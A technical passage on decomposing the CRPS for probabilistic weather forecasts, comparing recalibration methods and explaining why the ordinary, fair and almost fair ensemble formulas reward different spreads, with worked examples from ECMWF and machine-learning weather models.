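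Resolution is calculated as a remainder, so it can be negative. Arnold and colleagues give an example with a two-member ensemble that is always at −1/2 and 1/2, and outcomes that alternate between −1/6 and 1/6. Two thirds of the gap between the members lies above the first outcome and one third above the second. These average to one half, so Hersbach's reliability term is zero. The average CRPS is 0.250 and the uncertainty is 0.083, which leaves a resolution of −0.167. The forecast never changes, so its true resolution is zero, and the 0.167 comes from the members being too far apart. Arnold and colleagues propose a modified version that works better when outcomes equal a member, such as on days without rain. In this example it is wrong in the other direction, with a reliability term of 0.250 and a resolution of 0.083.

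The method also averages over different forecasts, so opposite errors can cancel. For example, a forecaster might issue a uniform distribution on −1 to 0 half the time and on 0 to 1 the other half, while outcomes in the lower range concentrate towards −1 and outcomes in the upper range towards 1. The lower forecasts are then too high and the upper ones too low, but together they can produce a flat histogram and a Hersbach reliability term of zero, so both checks miss the miscalibration. In this case the true reliability term is 1/30, a fifth of the average CRPS of 1/6.

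The CRPS is an integral of Brier scores over thresholds, so one can split the Brier score at each threshold and integrate the parts. At each threshold z, *isotonic regression* recalibrates the forecast probabilities F(z). It sorts the cases by increasing F(z) and marks each outcome 1 if it fell at or below z and 0 otherwise. Wherever this sequence falls, it averages the neighbouring values, repeating until the sequence never falls. The resulting values are the recalibrated probabilities. The method needs no bins, only the assumption that events shouldn't become rarer as their forecast probability rises. A quantile version does the same with the forecast's quantiles at each level.

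Reliability and resolution are never negative in either version. But both versions treat each threshold or level separately, so the recalibrated values may not form a distribution. Arnold and colleagues construct a case with two forecasts. The first is split evenly between 1 and 2, and the outcome is 3. The second is split evenly between 0 and 3, and the outcome is 0. The second forecast's recalibrated curve is 1 just above 0 but drops to 1/2 above 1, although a cumulative probability can never decrease. The reliability term is 0.50 when computed by thresholds and 0.81 when computed by quantiles. Its true value is the whole CRPS, which is 1, because each forecast determines its outcome.

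Arnold and colleagues' own method recalibrates whole distributions at once. It ranks one forecast above another if it gives at least as high a probability of exceeding every threshold. It then finds the set of distributions, one per case, that has the lowest average CRPS while keeping this order. The original forecasts keep the order, and so does using the overall distribution of outcomes for every case. The best set therefore scores at least as well as either, so neither reliability nor resolution can be negative.

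The weakness is that many pairs of forecasts can't be ordered. The cumulative distribution functions of two normal forecasts with different spreads always cross somewhere, if only far out in the tails. If few pairs are comparable, the search has almost no constraints and the recalibrated forecasts move close to the outcomes, as in Candille and Talagrand's method. Arnold and colleagues therefore cut off the tails outside a range that contains all the outcomes, so that crossings there no longer matter. They choose the range so that the average score changes by less than a thousandth.

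The method also assumes that higher forecasts precede higher outcomes, and it can miss errors that break this order. In one constructed example with such errors, the isotonic reliability term is 0.003 even with unlimited data, while the true value is 0.018.

### Five answers for Frankfurt

Arnold and colleagues applied all these methods to ECMWF's 52-member forecasts of the next day's precipitation at Frankfurt Airport in 2015 and 2016. The average CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty was 1.21 mm. The resolution column follows from the other terms.

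| Method | Reliability (mm) | Resolution (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Hersbach, modified | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Thresholds | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Quantiles | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Isotonic, whole distributions | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Candille and Talagrand | 0.75 | 1.21 |

Excluding the last row, where the method fails, miscalibration accounts for 11% to 45% of the score. Part of the order is guaranteed, because Arnold and colleagues prove that the isotonic term is never below the threshold or quantile terms and never above Candille and Talagrand's. Hersbach's term has no fixed place in the order. It was the lowest here but slightly above the isotonic term on a dataset of wine ratings.

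A reliability term is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it, and figures from different methods aren't comparable. For Frankfurt, the 0.08 from Hersbach's method is probably too low because the method lets opposite errors cancel. The isotonic figure of 0.34 may be too high because that method fits the recalibration to the same outcomes it then scores. A direct check is to train a correction on earlier years and measure how much it improves the score on later ones. Arnold and colleagues trained several corrections on data from 2007 to 2014, and these improved the CRPS considerably, so a substantial part of the miscalibration was real and could be corrected.

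### ECMWF's Gaussian shortcut

Developers often want to know why the CRPS changed between two versions of a model. For this, Leutbecher and Haiden built a tool at ECMWF that replaces the real data with a simple normal approximation. At each location and lead time it needs three quantities: the standard deviation ε of the ensemble mean's error, the ratio s of the ensemble spread to ε, and the ratio b of the bias to ε. The expected score, which Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, give in closed form, is

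C = (ε/√π) [ √(2 + 2s²) · exp(−b²/(2 + 2s²)) + √π · b · erf(b/√(2 + 2s²)) − s ]

where erf is the standard error function. With no bias and the right spread, the bracket equals 1 and C is ε/√π. If ω is the standard deviation of the outcomes, the three terms are

- reliability = C − ε/√π
- resolution = (ω − ε)/√π
- uncertainty = ω/√π

Setting ε = 1, ω = √2, s = 0.5 and b = 0 reproduces the overconfident forecaster in the signal-and-noise table.

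To explain a change in C, the tool substitutes the new version's values one at a time (error variance, then spread-error ratio, then bias) and records how much C changes at each step. The contributions add up exactly to the total change, but their shares depend somewhat on the order. When ECMWF tested an upgrade of its forecasting system in 2019, the CRPS for temperature high in the tropical atmosphere got worse by several percent. The tool attributed 86% of this to a change in bias, 14% to larger errors of the ensemble mean and less than 0.1% to the spread. The bias had changed by less than 0.1 degrees, but that was enough because it was about as large as the typical random error.

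The formula also shows that tuning a biased forecast on the CRPS can make its spread too large. If the bias equals one standard deviation of the error, C is lowest when the spread is about 1.47 times the right value, because a wide ensemble partly compensates for the bias. Subtracting the bias then leaves an over-dispersed forecast, which scores about 5% worse than one with the right spread. Leutbecher and Haiden recommend that developers also look at the CRPS of bias-corrected forecasts when they adjust the spread.

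They found that the approximation works well for temperature and similar variables in the upper air. It works less well for skewed quantities such as rainfall, and it assumes a constant spread, so an ensemble gets no credit for having a wider spread on days that are harder to predict. It also corrects only for bias and spread. In the earlier example, an ensemble mean that always doubles the signal has ε = √2, so the resolution comes out as zero, even though halving the ensemble mean would recover the signal exactly.

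### Running the diagnosis

The reference forecast determines what counts as resolution. If the test set mixes summer and winter, a forecast based only on the season has high resolution compared with the year-round distribution and none compared with the distribution for each season. Siegert split the CRPS of 27 years of European summer temperature forecasts using two references. Resolution was 0.079 degrees with the overall distribution as the reference and 0.043 with a forecast based on the previous summer's temperature. The reliability term was the same both times. A good reference is the forecast people would use if the model weren't available.

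For the same reason, it is best to compute the components separately for each season, site and lead time. The average CRPS of two combined samples is the weighted average of their scores, but this isn't true of the components, as Leutbecher (2016) points out in the training handout *Ensemble Verification II*.

The choice of method depends mostly on the number of cases. Candille and Talagrand's method is simple and correct if the model issues only a handful of distinct forecasts and each has enough cases. With up to some tens of thousands of cases, the isotonic method is the best general choice. It compares every pair of forecasts, so its running time grows with the square of the number of cases. For larger sets, Arnold and colleagues recommend the modified Hersbach method, whose running time grows in proportion to the number of cases times the number of members. A regression that corrects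 the ensemble's mean and spread with a few coefficients can supplement these methods with little extra computation. Siegert recalibrated the summer temperatures this way. The regression misses errors in the distribution's shape, but it is much less likely to fit noise.

Small samples bias the reliability and resolution terms upward. Suppose the model issues each distinct forecast k times, and we recalibrate by replacing the forecast with the distribution of the k outcomes that followed. The recalibrated forecast is scored on the same outcomes it was built from, so its score is too low, on average, by a fraction 1/k. Reliability and resolution are each calculated by subtracting this score, so both are too high by the same amount. The errors cancel in the total, but the model looks worse calibrated and better informed than it is. For a perfectly reliable forecaster with a score of 0.564 and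 k = 10, the estimated reliability term averages 0.056, which is more than halving the spread of the forecasts would add to the expected score. With k = 1 the excess is the entire score, which is why Candille and Talagrand's method fails when every forecast is distinct. Reducing the excess to a tenth of the increase from halving the spread takes about 120 cases per distinct forecast.

The isotonic method needs fewer cases because it pools neighbouring forecasts, but it is biased in the same direction. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), which uses the Brier version, warns that the fit can be optimistic on finite samples and treats it as a description of the errors rather than a deployable correction.

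The remedy is *cross-fitting*, which divides the cases into blocks, fits the recalibration on all blocks but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this for each block. Because the fit is imperfect, the recalibrated score is then too high instead of too low, and the reliability term can be slightly negative. On average, the ordinary and cross-fitted estimates lie on either side of the value that unlimited data would give. If they are far apart, there are too few cases for the method.

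Even with a perfect recalibration, chance differences between cases limit how precisely the reliability term can be estimated. In the signal-and-noise example, where that term is 0.046, the penalty for halving the spread varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.13. A hundred independent cases therefore give an estimate accurate to within about 0.026, and a thousand to within 0.008. Consecutive days or neighbouring sites share the same weather, so they count as fewer independent cases.

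A *bootstrap* gives intervals for real data by drawing many new samples from the cases, with replacement, and recomputing the terms on each. Drawing whole weeks or whole events keeps related cases together. Repeating the isotonic fit on every new sample is a mistake, because the sample contains exact copies of some cases and the fit matches them too closely, which pushes both terms up further. It is safer to cross-fit once, store each case's score before and after recalibration, and resample the differences. The interval is then somewhat too narrow, because it ignores the uncertainty in the fit.

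Little theory exists on how well these methods work for whole distributions. Dimitriadis and Puke describe earlier resampling methods as ad hoc and the large-sample behaviour of isotonic fits as unclear, especially for time series. They derive formal tests for forecasts of means and quantiles, using a linear recalibration. The usual formulas do not hold when a term is exactly zero, and their tests adjust for this. One can apply the tests to a few quantiles of a predictive distribution, such as those at the 5%, 50% and 95% levels.

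Testing the terms separately can also reveal differences that don't show in the total. Professional forecasters usually predict American inflation better than consumers do, but the difference in average score is mostly not significant. Dimitriadis and Puke found that the two groups were similarly calibrated but the professionals had significantly better resolution.

### What to change

If the reliability term is large, the rank histogram and the Gaussian tool help identify the error. A constant bias can be subtracted, and a wrong spread can be multiplied by a correction factor. Errors that depend on the forecast, such as an ensemble mean that always varies too much, need a regression or an isotonic fit. The correction should be fitted on data used in neither training nor the final test. Fitting it usually takes much less compute than retraining the model.

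Recalibration can't raise resolution. A recalibrated forecast depends only on the original one, so occasions with the same original forecast still get the same forecast afterwards. Resolution stays the same if the correction keeps different forecasts different, but can fall if it merges some of them. Among the corrections that Arnold and colleagues trained for Frankfurt and three other cities, methods with a fixed shape of distribution kept more of the resolution, while more flexible methods were better calibrated.

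Resolution can be low because the inputs lack the information or because the model fails to use it. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates the two causes by adding a term for the information lost between the inputs and the forecast. Suppose the forecaster with a score of 0.691 had been given the whole signal and had ignored half. The added term would be 0.691 − 0.564 = 0.127, and a better model could lower the score by that amount. If the forecaster had never received the other half, only new inputs would help. One way to test for lost information is to train a second model on both the forecasts and the inputs. If it scores better on new data than a recalibration of the forecasts alone, the first model is discarding useful information.

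A change in the uncertainty term means that the test cases have changed, so comparisons of the terms should stay within one dataset.

### Models trained on the CRPS

Evaluations of weather models trained on the CRPS have begun to use the decomposition. In *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) compared four models on rainfall over Africa. FGN was trained on the fair CRPS, which the next section explains. GenCast generates its ensemble by gradually removing noise from a random starting state, GraphCast produces a single forecast and was trained on squared error, and the IFS is ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Nath and colleagues recalibrated all four with a cross-fitted isotonic method and ranked them by the recalibrated score. That score is uncertainty minus resolution, so the ranking depends only on resolution.

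After recalibration, GraphCast performed about as well as FGN over the years for which both were available, even though it produces a single forecast with no uncertainty estimate. FGN was significantly better at longer lead times. At short range, then, recalibrating a single forecast may provide much of what an ensemble trained on the CRPS adds, while at long range the ensemble contains information that the single forecast lacks. Some of the test years overlap with the data used to fine-tune the models, so the comparison isn't entirely out-of-sample. The three AI models had a median advantage of about 5% over the IFS, but the IFS did better in dry, high-elevation areas.

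Other evaluations report the spread and the error separately, which gives a rougher version of the same split. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) describes a regional model trained on the CRPS. Its ensembles had too little spread, but their mean was more accurate than that of a physics-based regional ensemble for most variables. In the Gaussian tool's terms, the model had better resolution but a reliability fault that a wider spread would reduce. *U-Cast* (2026), on another AI weather model, reports a design variant with better dispersion but a worse CRPS. Because the two measures favor different designs, a developer could recalibrate both designs and compare their scores again before choosing.

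## Scoring a finite ensemble, and what a score of zero means

The last two sections gave expected scores for whole distributions, but a model that generates samples provides only a few ensemble members at a time. On average, the ordinary ensemble formula gives those members a worse score than the distribution they came from. The difference grows with the distance between members, so training on this formula makes a model generate members that are too close together.

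### Why members huddle

Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* illustrates the problem with a one-member ensemble. An event has a 25% chance of happening, and the single member must be a yes or a no. If the member is drawn honestly, with a 25% chance of being a yes, it differs from the outcome 37.5% of the time, so its average Brier score is 0.375. A member that is always a no averages a better 0.25. Although the Brier score is proper, it favours the constant no here because it also penalises the randomness that the honest draw adds.

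The penalty shrinks as the ensemble grows. For M members, the double sum in the ordinary formula covers M² pairs, and M of these pair a member with itself, at distance zero. If the members are independent draws from F, the average distance over all M² pairs is therefore only (1 − 1/M) E|X − X′|. The spread reward is too small by the same factor, which gives

expected ordinary score = CRPS(F, y) + E|X − X′| / (2M)

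The scoringrules documentation page *Ensemble forecasts* credits this result to Ferro and colleagues (2008). A reliable forecast has an average score of ½ E|X − X′|, so with M members its ordinary score is too high on average by a fraction 1/M, or 50% with two members, 10% with ten and 2% with fifty.

To see how much narrowing this encourages, suppose the outcome is standard normal and the members are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average CRPS of that distribution is √(2(1 + s²)/π) − s/√π, the formula used earlier to compare narrow and wide forecasts. The ordinary formula multiplies the second term, the spread reward, by k = 1 − 1/M, so its expected score is

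√(2(1 + s²)/π) − ks/√π

It is lowest where √2·s/√(1 + s²) = k, so the best spread satisfies

s² = k²/(2 − k²)

The correct spread is 1, but no finite ensemble reaches it:

| Members | Best spread under the ordinary formula | Outcomes inside the model's 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 70% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 83% |
| 16 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 89% |

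Ferro reports the same spreads for two, four and eight members. For large ensembles the shortfall is roughly 2/M. With two members, honest sampling scores 0.846 on average, which is worse than the 0.798 from placing both members at zero and reporting no uncertainty.

The ordinary formula is still proper for the distribution that gives each member equal probability. A forecaster who can choose where to put the members does best by placing them at the quantile levels (i − ½)/M, a result that Ferro credits to Bröcker (2012). For two members and a standard normal outcome, those positions are −0.67 and 0.67, and the average score is 0.636. A model that samples independently can't coordinate its members. It does best by narrowing its distribution, which lowers its average score from 0.846 to 0.746.

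The bias also distorts comparisons between ensembles of different sizes. For example, a reliable model with ten members averages 0.621 under the ordinary formula, while an overconfident model with fifty members and half the right spread averages 0.616. The worse model gets the better (lower) score because it has more members.

### The fair score

Ferro calls a score *fair* if its expected value, taken over both the random members and the outcome, is best when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome. Fairness only ensures that a forecaster who has to sample does best by sampling from the right distribution. No score can make a forecaster prefer random members to well-chosen ones, because for any fixed distribution of outcomes some particular set of members has the best expected score.

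The *fair CRPS* leaves the self-pairs out of the average:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

If the members are drawn independently from F, the expected value of this score is exactly CRPS(F, y) for any outcome y and any ensemble size. In the earlier example, with members 3, 4 and 8 and outcome 5, this formula divides the double sum of 20 by 12 instead of 18. The score is 2 − 1.667 = 0.333, compared with 0.889 under the ordinary formula.

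The formula needs at least two members. With only one, the second term is zero divided by zero. Code that drops this term computes the absolute error, which is lowest on average when the forecast is the median. Ferro shows that no useful fair score exists for a single member, because the forecaster could always pick the one value with the best expected score.

The choice between the two formulas often makes little difference to rankings. Ferro compared them on seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Météo-France, and the two systems ranked in the same order under both. The ordinary scores were 51 and 42 mm per month and the fair scores were 49 and 39, with standard errors of 6.5 to 8.8.

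The difference is larger when ensembles are small or vary in size. *Deterministic and probabilistic neural surrogates of global hybrid-Vlasov simulations* (2026) compares ensembles of 2, 5 and 10 members from models that imitate plasma simulations, and finds that their CRPS differs by less than 0.1%. It attributes this to the CRPS evaluating the underlying distribution. That is true of the fair formula, but under the ordinary formula a reliable forecast's average score would fall by 27% as the ensemble grew from two members to ten.

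All of this assumes that the members are independent. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (2026) reports that if they share information, an apparent gain in the fair score can come from over-dispersion, as the next section explains.

### When the score is zero

The ordinary score is the area under a squared gap, so it is zero only if the ensemble's curve coincides with the step at the outcome, which means that every member equals the outcome. The fair score can be zero for much worse ensembles. To see when, rewrite it as a sum over pairs of different members:

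fair CRPS = (1/(M(M − 1))) Σ ( |x − y| + |x′ − y| − |x − x′| ), with each pair x, x′ counted once

If x and x′ lie on opposite sides of the outcome, the distance between them is the sum of their distances to it, and the bracket is zero. The same is true if either of them equals the outcome. If both lie on the same side, the bracket is twice the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the fair CRPS is an average over pairs in which each pair contributes

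- zero, if the outcome lies between its members or equals one of them
- the distance from the outcome to the nearer member, otherwise.

With members 3, 4 and 8 and outcome 5, only the pair 3 and 4 lies on one side of the outcome. That pair contributes 1 and the other two contribute 0, so the average over the three pairs is 0.333, as before.

The score is therefore zero exactly when no two members lie strictly on the same side of the outcome. With two members, any pair that brackets the outcome gets a perfect score, however far apart they are. With more than two, at least M − 2 members must equal the outcome, and if two differ from it, they must lie on opposite sides. Published descriptions usually mention only the case where all members but one equal the outcome.

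An ensemble with members −5, 0 and 7 has a fair score of zero when the outcome is 0. The members' distances to the outcome average 4. The distances between members are 5, 7 and 12, so the double sum is 48, and dividing by 12 gives 4, which cancels the first term. An ensemble of −500, 0 and 700 would also score zero. The members −1, 1 and 2 are closer to the outcome on average, but their fair score is 0.333 because 1 and 2 lie on the same side of it. The ordinary formula reverses the ranking, giving 0.667 to −1, 1 and 2 and 1.333 to −5, 0 and 7.

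Other fair formulas can't avoid this flaw. For yes/no events, Ferro proves that any fair score that ignores the order of the members must give an ensemble with one wrong member the same score as a perfect one. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and the forecaster draws ten members with that probability. The ensemble contains at least one yes about 10% of the time, but the event occurs in only 1% of those cases. If the score penalized a lone wrong yes, the forecaster would be penalized nearly every time a yes appeared. For a sufficiently rare event, these penalties would outweigh the occasional benefit, and the forecaster would do better never to include a yes, so the score would not be fair.

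The fair CRPS adds up fair yes/no scores over all thresholds. If at most one member lies below the outcome and at most one above, every threshold has at most one member on the wrong side and so contributes zero.

### Why one zero is no evidence of skill

The fair score is right on average, but a single score is weak evidence about the forecast. Suppose again that the outcome is standard normal and that two independent members are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The table shows how often the members bracket the outcome, which gives a score of zero.

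| Spread of the forecast | Cases with a score of zero | Average score in the other cases | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.77 | 0.610 |
| 1 (true) | 33% | 0.85 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 44% | 1.16 | 0.656 |
| 10 | 50% | 4.72 | 2.377 |

Zeros become more common as the forecast gets wider. A forecast ten times too wide scores zero half the time, more often than the correct one. The other half of the time, both members land on the same side of the outcome, usually far from it. These misses make its overall average score four times as bad as the correct forecast's.

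A developer who picks out the cases with the best fair scores will therefore find many in which the outcome happened to fall between the two members of a very wide pair. For the same reason, the fraction of zero scores and the median score over cases are poor measures of quality. With a spread of 10, the median is close to zero. The guarantee holds only for the mean over many cases, and only if the members are independent.

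### Members with no gradient

The same cancellation affects training. As in the first section, the pull on a member is the rate at which the score falls as that member moves towards the outcome. Under the fair formula, the pull on a member above the outcome is 2n/(M(M − 1)), where n is the number of members above it. For a member below the outcome, n is the number of members below it. The outermost member on either side has n = 0, so there is no pull on it. In the 3, 4, 8 ensemble with outcome 5, the fair formula pulls only on the member at 4. The ordinary formula also pulls on the outer two, by 1/9 each.

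Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues (2026) work through the two-member case in *DLESyM-Ocean*, which presents a model of the upper ocean and sea ice. If the outcome lies between the two members, the score is zero and neither receives a gradient. If both members are on the same side of the outcome, the score equals the distance to the nearer one, so only that member receives a gradient. In larger ensembles the score is usually positive, but the outermost members can still move farther from the outcome without raising the score.

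These vanishing gradients don't bias training by themselves, because the gradient of the fair score, averaged over many draws of independent members, equals the gradient of the true CRPS. A member that is outermost in one draw may be in the middle in the next. But a model updates its parameters after a limited number of draws. An update that improves the other members can move an outlier further away, and the outlier contributes no gradient in that batch to counteract this. The problem is probably worst early in training, when forecasts are poor and parameters change quickly.

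Low numerical precision makes a zero score more likely for ensembles of three or more. With exact real numbers, a member would almost never equal a continuous outcome. But developers commonly train large models with 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. In the popular bfloat16 format, the numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, so slightly different values become identical after rounding. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) warn of this effect in *AIFS-CRPS*, which describes a global weather model trained on the CRPS. The finer of their two grids has 542,080 points, so even a one-in-a-thousand coincidence would occur at hundreds of points for each variable at every training step.

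*FourCastNet 3* (2025), on another global weather model, reports that the fair CRPS occasionally made training unstable, but only in the early stages. The model's developers started with the ordinary formula and 16 members, enough to limit the narrowing (in the normal example, the best spread would be 0.89). They then switched to the fair formula, with two members for further training and four for fine-tuning.

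Training with the plain fair formula from the start can also work. In *Uncertainty-aware Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials via Learned Functional Perturbations*, Zaghen, Zhdanov and colleagues (2026) used it with ten samples per case to train a network to predict the positions of charged particles. The network had a better CRPS than a Bayesian alternative and an ensemble of three separately trained networks.

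With ten normal members, the ordinary formula gives the best expected score at 0.83 times the true spread, not at zero, so Zaghen and colleagues overstate the danger when they say that leaving out the self-pairs prevents a collapse to a single point. Their own ensembles were still too narrow under the fair formula, which leaves those pairs out. The spread-error ratio was 0.75 with 1,000 training examples, 0.83 with 3,000 (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence) and 0.88 with 10,000. Because the ratio rose as the training set grew, the remaining under-dispersion probably came from limited data, which the fair formula does not correct.

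### The almost fair score

Lang and colleagues' remedy is to mix the two formulas:

almost fair CRPS = α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × ordinary CRPS

They set α to 0.95. Neither part can be negative, so for any α below 1 the mixture is zero only when both parts are zero, which requires every member to equal the outcome. The ensemble −5, 0, 7 now scores 0.05 × 1.333 = 0.067, and moving −5 and 7 further from 0 raises the score.

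A little algebra shows how the three formulas are related. Each can be written as

(1 − w) × fair CRPS + w × average distance from the members to the outcome

where w is 0 for the fair formula, 1/M for the ordinary one and (1 − α)/M for the almost fair one. The average distance alone would be lowest with every member at the median, so w measures how strongly a formula encourages members to huddle. It also determines the pull on the outermost members.

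| Formula | w | Members 3, 4, 8, outcome 5 | Members −5, 0, 7, outcome 0 | Pull on an outermost member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/M | 0.889 | 1.333 | 1/M² |
| Almost fair, α = 0.95 | 0.05/M | 0.361 | 0.067 | 0.05/M² |
| Fair | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

The almost fair formula brings back a little of the original bias. The earlier calculation applies, with k = 1 − w. With α = 0.95, the best spread is 0.95 for two members, 0.975 for four and 0.99 for ten. With this α, the almost fair formula narrows an ensemble as much as the ordinary formula would with twenty times as many members. The model's 90% intervals then contain 88% of outcomes with two members and 89% with four.

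Raising α reduces the bias and the pull on outliers. With α = 0.99 and two members, the best spread would be 0.99 of the correct spread, but the pull on an outermost member would be five times weaker. Most developers have kept the original value of 0.95. Camilletti, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *IRENE*, follow Lang and colleagues in using it, with ten members, for short-range rain forecasts over Italy. Espinosa and colleagues use it with two members, in a version of the score for small patches of ocean. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, also keep it for their baseline. Camilletti and colleagues call the almost fair score strictly proper, but this is only approximately true for randomly drawn members, because the best spread is slightly below the correct one.

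Calculating the average error and the average distance between members separately and then subtracting saves computation, but at low precision, rounding the two large numbers can lose a small score. Lang and colleagues instead sum |x − y| + |x′ − y| − (1 − ε)|x − x′| over all pairs, with ε = (1 − α)/M, so that every term is non-negative.

### Which formula, and how many members

For evaluation, the choice of formula depends on how people will use the ensemble. If they will receive exactly these members and treat them as the full distribution, the ordinary formula measures what they get, including the harm from having few members. In that case, the ensemble being scored should be the same size as the one users will receive. The scoringrules package uses the ordinary formula by default because decision-makers have only the members to go on. This formula is also right for members placed deliberately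 at quantiles.

The fair formula is better when the members are independent samples and the aim is to judge the model that produced them. It is also better for comparing ensembles of different sizes. A forecast given as a full distribution needs neither correction, since the CRPS can be computed directly from the distribution.

Small ensembles make the fair score noisier without biasing it. For a reliable normal forecast, estimating the average score to a given precision takes about 2.8 times as many independent cases with two members as with unlimited members, 1.7 times as many with four, and 1.3 times as many with eight. Eight to ten members are therefore a sensible minimum when test cases are scarce. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* cites Leutbecher (2019) for a similar finding, that eight members are enough to estimate differences in score between systems.

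When cases are plentiful and the number of model runs is the limit, two members per case are more efficient than eight. Matching the precision of a hundred cases with unlimited members takes about 570 runs with two members per case and 1,060 with eight. This probably helps to explain why such small ensembles work in training, although the calculation is for the score, not its gradient. Lang and colleagues trained their coarser model with four members and their finer one with two, to save computing resources. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* compared training with 4, 8 and 16 members and found no consistent effect on coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the model's intervals. Under the ordinary formula, coverage should improve noticeably as the ensemble grows.

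For training on independent samples, the almost fair formula with α = 0.95 is a good default, with two members if memory is limited and four or more if it isn't. Once training is stable, the fair formula is a reasonable alternative that removes the last few percent of narrowing. The ordinary formula is safe only with large ensembles, since the spread that scores best is still about 4% too small with fifty members. Checking the spread on held-out data with a larger ensemble is worthwhile whichever formula is used, because a shortfall of a few percent is easy to correct by rescaling.

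## How members that share information lower the score without better forecasts

The fair CRPS, which leaves each member's zero distance to itself out of the average distance between members, matches the CRPS of the underlying distribution only if the members are independent draws from it given the inputs. The members of a weather ensemble resemble each other because they all start from nearly the same observed atmosphere, but this resemblance doesn't violate the condition. The match is no longer guaranteed when a member's value depends on the other members' values.

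Suppose a model always issues two members, one at −100 and one at 100, in random order. Any outcome between them gets a fair score of zero. Each member alone is equally likely to be −100 or 100, and the CRPS of that distribution is 50 for every outcome in the range. Two independent draws from it would land on opposite sides of the outcome half the time, scoring zero, and on the same side half the time, scoring 100 on average. The coordinated pair scores lower because its members never land on the same side.

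To see the general mechanism, let X₁ and X₂ be two members of the same ensemble, and let X and X′ be independent draws from F, the distribution of a single member. The CRPS subtracts half of E|X − X′| as its spread reward, but the fair formula can only measure distances within the ensemble, so it subtracts half of E|X₁ − X₂|. Roberts, in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, calls the difference

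Δ = E|X₁ − X₂| − E|X − X′|

and the expected fair score is then CRPS(F, y) − ½Δ. In the example, the members are always 200 apart while independent draws are 100 apart on average, so Δ is 100 and the score is 50 too low. Δ is positive when members avoid each other, so training on the fair score encourages a model to push them apart if its design allows this. If all the members share a random error, Δ is negative and the score gets worse.

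Dependence affects the ordinary formula less. With N members, it lowers the expected score by Δ(N − 1)/(2N) instead of Δ/2, and the formula's usual penalty for a finite ensemble still applies. In the example, dependence lowers the score by 25 and the penalty raises it by 25, so the ordinary score is 50.

### Where coordinated members score best

*Evaluating raw ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score* (Bröcker, 2012) shows that a model that can choose where to put its M members gets the best average ordinary score by placing the i-th lowest at the quantile level (i − ½)/M.

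Moving one member slightly upwards shows why. If G is the true distribution, the member at xᵢ moves away from the outcome with probability G(xᵢ) and towards it otherwise, so the average error changes at the rate (2G(xᵢ) − 1)/M. It also moves away from the i − 1 members below it and towards the M − i above it, so the spread reward changes at the rate (2i − M − 1)/M². The expected score is best when these rates are equal, at G(xᵢ) = (i − ½)/M. The best positions for four members are therefore the 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% quantiles, which summarise the distribution sensibly.

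For the fair formula, M² becomes M(M − 1) and the best level becomes (i − 1)/(M − 1). The lowest member then belongs at the 0% quantile and the highest at the 100% quantile, which are infinitely far away for a normal distribution. If the outcome is standard normal, members fixed at −100, 0 and 100 have an average fair score of 0.27, less than half the 0.56 for independent draws from the true distribution.

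Even sensibly placed members get a misleading fair score. Two members at the 25% and 75% quantiles of a standard normal outcome get an average fair score of 0.30, although the CRPS of the true distribution is 0.56. Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, also found in simulations that the fair formula gave values that were too low for ensembles made of quantiles. The ordinary formula with Bröcker's levels was the most accurate combination they tried. With a few tens of quantiles, it estimated the CRPS of the full distribution more precisely than the other combinations did with several hundred.

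The formula has no general correction, because no useful score is fair for every form of dependence between members. For yes/no events, Ferro derives a fair version of the Brier score for members with a known, constant correlation, but he also constructs a form of dependence for which the only fair scores ignore the ensemble. Forecasters rarely know how their members depend on each other, and estimating the correlation from the ensemble being scored makes the score unfair again.

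### A correction that uses the ensemble mean

Members become dependent through *post-processing*, which corrects the systematic errors of an existing ensemble, more often than through deliberate placement at −100 and 100. Roberts works through a simple case where the outcome is a signal plus noise, and each raw member is the same signal plus its own independent noise. Suppose, as in the earlier signal-and-noise example, that the signal and each noise term are normal with variance 1. The raw ensemble is then perfect, and its fair score averages 0.564 at any size, which no real forecast can beat.

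The correction adjusts each member using the ensemble mean:

corrected member = b × ensemble mean + c × (raw member − ensemble mean)

The raw ensemble is already perfect, so the right choice is b = c = 1, which leaves it unchanged. With three members, minimising the expected score instead gives b = 0.75 under both formulas, because the mean of three noisy members varies more than the signal does. The ordinary formula gives c = 0.97, but the fair formula gives c = 2.37.

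Two ratios measure the damage to the ensemble. The *spread-error ratio* is the typical distance of the members from their mean, divided by the typical error of that mean. In a perfect ensemble of N members with noise of variance 1, the members' average squared distance from their mean is 1 − 1/N, while the mean's average squared error is 1 + 1/N, because averaging N members leaves noise of variance 1/N in the mean. Multiplying the ratio by √((N + 1)/(N − 1)) therefore makes it one for a perfect ensemble. The *variance ratio* is the total variance of the members over all cases, divided by the variance of the outcomes, and should also be one.

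The table shows the effect of minimising the fair score for three ensemble sizes. The third column applies the same b and c to an ensemble with unlimited members, and the last column shows the variance ratio from minimising the ordinary score instead.

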